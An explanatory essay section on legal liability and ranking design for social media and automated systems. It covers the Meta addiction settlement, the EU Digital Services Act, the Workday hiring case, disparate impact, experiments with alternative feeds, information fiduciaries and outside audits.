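### Product defect or editorial choice?

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for Meta but thinks both verdicts are dangerous. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he explains that Section 230, an American law, protects websites from being sued over what their users post. The plaintiffs got around it by suing over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations rather than over posts. The Los Angeles judge accepted that these claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues".

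Masnick argues that the harm from Instagram must come from its posts, because nobody would get hooked on an Instagram with all the same features if every post were a video of paint drying. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who says that a social media service consists of other people's content and that arranging it is what publishers do. Goldman calls the line between design and publication "illusory". Masnick warns that if arranging posts can be a product defect, every forum and search engine is exposed to lawsuits, including small ones that can't afford a trial.

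The paint example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but it doesn't show that design contributes nothing. If Instagram kept the same posts but removed autoplay, the endless feed and late-night notifications, and people then used it less compulsively, the design would have been part of the cause.

Goldman's objection applies much more strongly to some features than to others. A notification at 2 a.m. interrupts a child's sleep whatever the post is about, and a court can judge it without judging anyone's speech. Personalised ranking determines which posts people see, which is close to what an editor does. A verdict that covers both doesn't show which one the jurors objected to.

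In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed according to its own content standards as protected expression. It expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. An operator that defends its ranking as merely following users' clicks may therefore find it harder to claim the ranking as its own speech.

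### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The states accused the company of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the dangers and collecting data on under-13s without parental consent. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended its record.

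Eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, apparently because it counts a large award to Texas. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Part of the deal depends on Meta's competitors. The table follows the account that Meta (2026) gave in its announcement.

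| | At first | If YouTube and TikTok adopt the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's total payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion, if both also make matching payments |

The stricter daily limit is less strict than it looks, because a teenager who splits two hours evenly between Facebook and Instagram would get the same time under either version.

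Only a parent can lift the time limit and the night block, and neither applies to direct messages. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and let teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalised recommendations. Ranking stays personalised unless a teenager or parent changes it. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), an independent auditor will have wide access to information and may take concerns to the states.

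The guaranteed payment averages about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It goes to the states rather than to the young people on whose behalf they sued. California's share is earmarked for preventing or treating harm to young people, but the state's legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it.

The settlement brought changes within months that a verdict and years of appeals might not have. It also ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify, so the public lost a chance to hear who knew what. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Florida's attorney general called it a "weak payoff attempt", according to *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026).

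Private claims continued with a second Los Angeles trial, brought by an 18-year-old and a 16-year-old, which reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled with the older plaintiff without disclosing the terms, as *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. K.G.M.'s case therefore remains the only Los Angeles test case to have produced a verdict.

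### Europe's duty to look

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health. An operator can break the law just by failing to look for these risks, and regulators don't have to prove that its app injured a particular person. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design, and against Facebook and Instagram that May. Its quickest result concerned TikTok Lite, an app that let users in France and Spain earn points by watching videos and inviting friends, then exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. The Commission objected that TikTok had launched the scheme without assessing its risks. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the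 EU.

In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app also broke the law, through its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long children spent on the app at night. TikTok called this depiction of its platform "categorically false". A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes any final decision.

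### Whose agent is the software company?

Operators sometimes try to pass responsibility to the software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight. When Moffatt sued, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

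Responsibility is harder to assign when one company makes the software and another uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

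American employment law applies to employers and their agents. An agent here is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so the dispute was about Workday's role, not whether its software has goals. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent, because he alleged that employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates, which they traditionally do themselves. Supplying a spreadsheet that sorts applicants as an employer directs would not make a company an agent under this theory.

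The ruling addressed only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

If courts adopt this reasoning, it will ease the problem of many hands. A single employer sees only its own rejections, which may be too few to reveal a pattern, whereas a supplier can examine rejections across thousands of employers. Employers would still be responsible even if the supplier were liable, because they chose the software and could have asked for test results.

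### Liability without intent

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims about the software's effects continue. American law has recognised such claims since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the Court held that the company's intentions did not excuse them.

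Lawyers call this disparate impact. Under the main employment law, a claim has three stages. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Like a claim of divergence, this last stage compares what the operator did with something it could feasibly have done instead.

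As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines treat a pass rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign of disparity. If a model passes 50% of men and 35% of women, women's rate is 35/50, or 70%, of men's, which is below the threshold. This isn't conclusive, because small samples can produce such gaps by chance.

Liability of this kind gives employers much less reason to avoid checking for harm, since they can lose in court whether or not they knew about it. The penalties are milder than those for intentional discrimination, which partly addresses the concern some people have that it is unfair to hold a company liable for a harm it didn't intend. Under the main employment law, courts can order an employer to change its practice and give back pay to the people it rejected, but they can award punitive damages only if the discrimination was intentional.

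Enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order didn't repeal the employment laws, so people like Mobley can still sue, but they have to find evidence that companies hold and that government investigators could have demanded. Britain and the EU have a similar rule against indirect discrimination, which requires an employer to show that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

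The EU is also extending liability without fault to software. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, people injured by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive could therefore compensate some people harmed by a system whose operator was careful. It won't help a traveller whom a booking site steers to a worse room, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It doesn't cover discrimination on its own either.

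## What brings a system closer to its user's interests?

A court can make an operator pay for harm, but someone still has to decide what the software should do instead. If optimizing for engagement caused the harm, the obvious fix is to rank by something else, and researchers have tested several alternatives on real users.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders write ranking software for its users. William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues used this in an experiment published in Nature in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second put the newest posts first. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to the few people who post the most and are the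 most extreme.

The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed. After the election, people with the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

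The university's two accounts of the diversified feed don't quite match. According to Northwestern's announcement, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the researchers made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out the prominence of different users. If the announcement is right, the researchers built part of the drop in toxicity into the feed, and the more informative result is that users didn't enjoy the feed any less.

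The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves, to imitate what large platforms run. A company that has tuned its ranking for years might offer a more enjoyable feed, which would be harder to beat. And because Bluesky's users lean left, the result may not carry over to other platforms.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found a small downside for users. In it, 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Each person got either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives, four designed to reduce political hostility and one to improve people's knowledge of the news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People given an alternative spent 0.37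 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations.

Two of the five feeds accounted for most of that decline. One inserted news from credible outlets, and the other showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Both may be good for a democracy without giving users what they opened the app for. A third feed, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced hostility without making people's experience measurably worse. None of the effects is large, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

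Users have interests besides enjoyment. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment in which one alternative feed led people to judge facts more accurately than either a random feed or an engagement-ranked one did.

### Ranking by values

Instead of choosing a better target for everyone, an operator could let each user choose their own. In Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, a language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of the 19 values in Schwartz's scheme. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The software then multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results:

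score = sum of (user's weight × post's rating)

Suppose someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post that rates 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3.

The researchers tested whether people could tell the difference. In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified which contained more of that value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better with caring (90%) than with avoiding upsetting others (47%). In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed a single weight later recognised their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one.

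These experiments show that the tool does roughly what people ask, but not that people would enjoy the resulting feed or keep using it. A post about a cancelled train may be exactly what a commuter needs, but it would score close to zero because it expresses few values. Stanford HAI reported that Epstein, who worked on both this tool and the audit of values on X, warned that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes. Milli and colleagues' ranking by stated preference raised a similar worry.

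### Asking users, and choosing the question

Large platforms have taken the less radical approach of adding survey answers to the existing formula. They ask a small random sample of users about a post they have just seen, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and give that prediction a weight alongside likes and replies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which said they already did this. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

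Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that users agreed with 48% of the matches that the company's older rules had made between Facebook's short videos and their interests. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking produced 5.4% more high ratings, 6.8% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. In this case, matching videos more closely to what users said they wanted also benefited the operator.

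How well a survey serves users depends on its question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions, which asked users whether a video had been worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Only the third significantly improved predictions of who would come back the next day, so the researchers built that one into the ranking.

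Their formula leaves most posts alone. A post gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a "likely to return" answer is above 0.76, and a penalty if it is below 0.38:

penalty = β × (0.38 − predicted chance)

With β at 0.5, a post with a predicted chance of 0.18 loses 0.10. In a 14-day test, "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6% and visits per user rose by 0.03%. Users probably got a slightly better feed, but Meta picked the question because it predicted return visits. Habit brings people back as reliably as a good video does, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two.

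### What a better feed costs the operator

Operators often reject a change because it reduces use, but the size of the reduction depends on when they measure it. Cunningham and colleagues collected results that companies had disclosed or that had leaked.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen after three months |
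| Facebook removed some quality signals, such as clickbait detection, for a test group | Activity up on most measures after a month, with views up about 0.4% | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook used a roughly chronological feed | Time down 3% after ten days (2018 test) | Time down 20% on average over three months (2020 test) |

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Results from a test that short would have favored keeping the tabloid videos on YouTube and dropping Facebook's clickbait detector, and both decisions would have eventually lost users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. Longer tests would therefore remove some of the conflict between operators and users without making either worse off.

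Platforms that want to keep their users have a reason to remove some harmful content, but not all of it. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from sensitive content, such as abuse and extreme politics. Low-quality content disappoints people and eventually drives them away, while sensitive content often keeps them coming back. When Facebook tested demoting posts that users considered "bad for the world", people opened the app less often. The company then approved a weaker version that left more of those posts in the feed, according to The Week's *Facebook employees reportedly argue for making post-election 'calmer, less divisive' news feed*.

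A company's income doesn't always fall when people engage less with its product. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a 2018 test in which Facebook almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. They engaged much less and hid 50% more posts, but the company earned more from advertising as they scrolled. An operator that cared only about that month's advertising income would have kept the feed that users liked less.

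### Letting users switch the ranking off

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes. That version doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it still selects for engagement, though by other users rather than the viewer.

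An operator can also make the option inconvenient. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. Even when the choice lasts, it may not improve the feed. Cunningham and colleagues note that Facebook's 2020 test of a chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70%, because the normal ranking had been filtering some of it out. Gauthier and colleagues found that when people on X switch ranking off, they still follow the accounts it led them to follow.

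On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use such controls. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Many more people use a setting when it is on by default. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers from the start, 35% left them hidden. This is why it matters that time limits for teenagers are on by default under Meta's settlement with the states.

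Companies know how powerful defaults are. By 2020, Meta's growth team had estimated that the company would lose 1.5 million users if it made accounts private by default, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight's summary of court filings (2025).

Even when few people use a control, their choices can improve everyone's feed. Facebook found in 2022 that ranking posts using predictions of who would dismiss them raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Some controls have only a brief effect, though. Meta says that choosing "Show less" temporarily lowers the score of similar posts.

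Users could also get their ranking from someone other than the platform. On Bluesky, tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let people build and share their own feeds. On X or Facebook, an independent tool usually has to rearrange what the platform has already selected, and browser extensions can't change the phone apps. An outside developer has no advertising income to protect, but as the two-selves model shows, a tool that learns only from clicks will make the same mistakes as the platform.

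Controls can also help shoppers. A traveller who sorts hotels by price stops the site's commission from affecting their order, but also loses any useful information in the default ranking about which rooms are good.

### A duty of loyalty

Patients and clients can't easily check the advice of doctors and lawyers, so the law requires these professionals to put their patients' and clients' interests first, an obligation called a fiduciary duty. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies are in a similar position, because people depend on them, hand over personal data and can't see how the companies use it. He proposed treating these companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like a doctor's but narrower. They could still earn money from advertising, but couldn't use people's data to manipulate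 or betray them.

Such a duty mainly targets steering and deliberate manipulation. It would do less about unintended bias, because a loyal operator can still have bad data. A duty to take care would give the operator a reason to check, though.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), object that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Directors of most large American technology companies already owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. If Facebook makes money by keeping people scrolling and showing them targeted advertisements, doing what is best for users will often lower the value of its shares. Medicine, by contrast, doesn't depend on making patients worse off, even if a doctor may be tempted to order an unnecessary test. Khan and Pozen also fear that a vague promise of loyalty would reduce the pressure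 for stronger measures, such as breaking companies up or banning some kinds of advertising.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must serve shareholders within the law. A factory owner can't ignore safety rules because they reduce profits, and a legal duty to users would work the same way. This answers the objection about conflicting legal duties, but it leaves open how much loyalty the law should require. In the steering formula, complete loyalty means setting λ, the weight on the operator's income, to zero. Few companies that depend on commissions or advertising could do that without changing their business. A ban on outright manipulation would be easier to follow, but a hotel site could obey it and still list the room with the higher commission first.

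Some evidence suggests that duties of this kind change what human advisers sell. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied American brokers who sold variable annuities, a complicated retirement product whose fees vary widely. After the government proposed a fiduciary rule for brokers in 2016, sales of the high-fee versions fell by 52%. A court struck the rule down in 2018. A similar duty would be harder to enforce for social media feeds, because regulators can compare an annuity's fees with those of its rivals, but nobody publishes how much a feed harms each user.

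In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey and colleagues apply the idea of loyalty to the design of software that advises people or acts for them. They define a system as loyal to the extent that its designers have minimised conflicts of interest, disclosed those that remain, and put the user's interests first. They suggest loyalty could be a selling point, but also consider regulation in case the market doesn't reward it.

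A market for loyal systems works only if buyers can recognise them. People in Tang and colleagues' chatbot study preferred answers that contained unlabelled advertising, so they might have chosen the less loyal product. The flight tests showed that instructing a chatbot to be loyal isn't enough, so somebody outside the company would need to check its advice.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed more specific rules in a draft Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the draft may change considerably.

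The EU's draft Digital Fairness Act would ban "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. Companies could be fined up to 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses, according to *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The draft also covers personalised prices and AI agents that act for consumers, but *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear how well the Act would protect people in those areas.

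Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the draft includes an off switch for addictive features. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The figures on defaults support this objection. If autoplay stays on until someone turns it off, most of the people it harms will probably leave it on.

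The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 a year for each person in the EU. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many people would use the new controls and what an hour of their time is worth.

### Do subscriptions remove the conflict?

An operator that charges users instead of advertisers can still have the same financial reason to keep people watching. Suppose an advertising-funded app earns 2p a minute, so an extra hour of use brings in £1.20. A rival charges a monthly fee, and each subscriber who renews is worth £60 in future payments. If an extra hour of use makes renewal 2 percentage points more likely, that hour is also worth 0.02 × £60 = £1.20 to the rival.

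The subscription-funded rival gains nothing from an hour that leaves its customer less inclined to renew, while the advertising-funded app still collects its £1.20. Charging users should therefore discourage content that people regret soon enough to cancel their subscriptions. It does less to discourage habitual use, and the companion apps that responded to users' goodbyes by appealing to guilt and curiosity often earn their money from subscriptions.

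Paying can also create conflicts that a free service doesn't have. An operator profits from subscribers who have stopped using the service but haven't cancelled. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. A chatbot's operator pays for the computing power used in each answer, so if it charges a flat fee, it has a reason to use a cheaper model when the user may not notice.

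Operators can still steer users who pay for a subscription. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, record labels accept a lower royalty on chosen songs in return for making them more likely to appear in some of Spotify's automatic playlists. Songs therefore still have different profit margins, even though the listener pays a monthly fee. Meta's paid version of Facebook and Instagram in Europe removes the advertisements but keeps the engagement ranking. Whether a subscription has removed a conflict of interest depends on whether the operator still earns more from some recommendations than from others.

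### What outsiders can check

Most of the remedies above depend on someone checking that the operator has done what it promised. Auditors without access to the operator's systems can compare outputs by sending matched job applications, running identical advertisements or copying volunteers' feeds. These methods are good at finding differences in treatment and don't require the operator's cooperation.

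Audits are much worse at finding small or rare harms than large, common ones. Suppose a hiring system passes 50% of men and 40% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard, an auditor needs nearly 400 applications from each sex. If 45% of women pass, the auditor needs about 1,600 from each, because halving a gap roughly quadruples the sample required. The Instacart investigation, by comparison, had 193 usable submissions.

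A system's outputs also don't show why it behaves as it does. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health score's bias to its target only because they had rare access to internal data. Since October 2025, researchers approved under the Digital Services Act have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public. The rule covers Amazon and Booking.com as well as social media, but not insurers or suppliers of hiring software. Operators may resist giving researchers access even to public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

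Requiring companies to commission audits has had disappointing results so far. Since July 2023, New York City has made employers publish a yearly bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found audits from only 18. The others may still have been following the law, since it applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do. But an applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses.

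Even complete records cover only what an operator did. Someone has to run a different ranking to find out how it would affect users, as Facebook did when it cut the angry emoji's weight to zero. Under the European rules, researchers can request the results of tests a platform has already run, but they cannot require it to run new ones.
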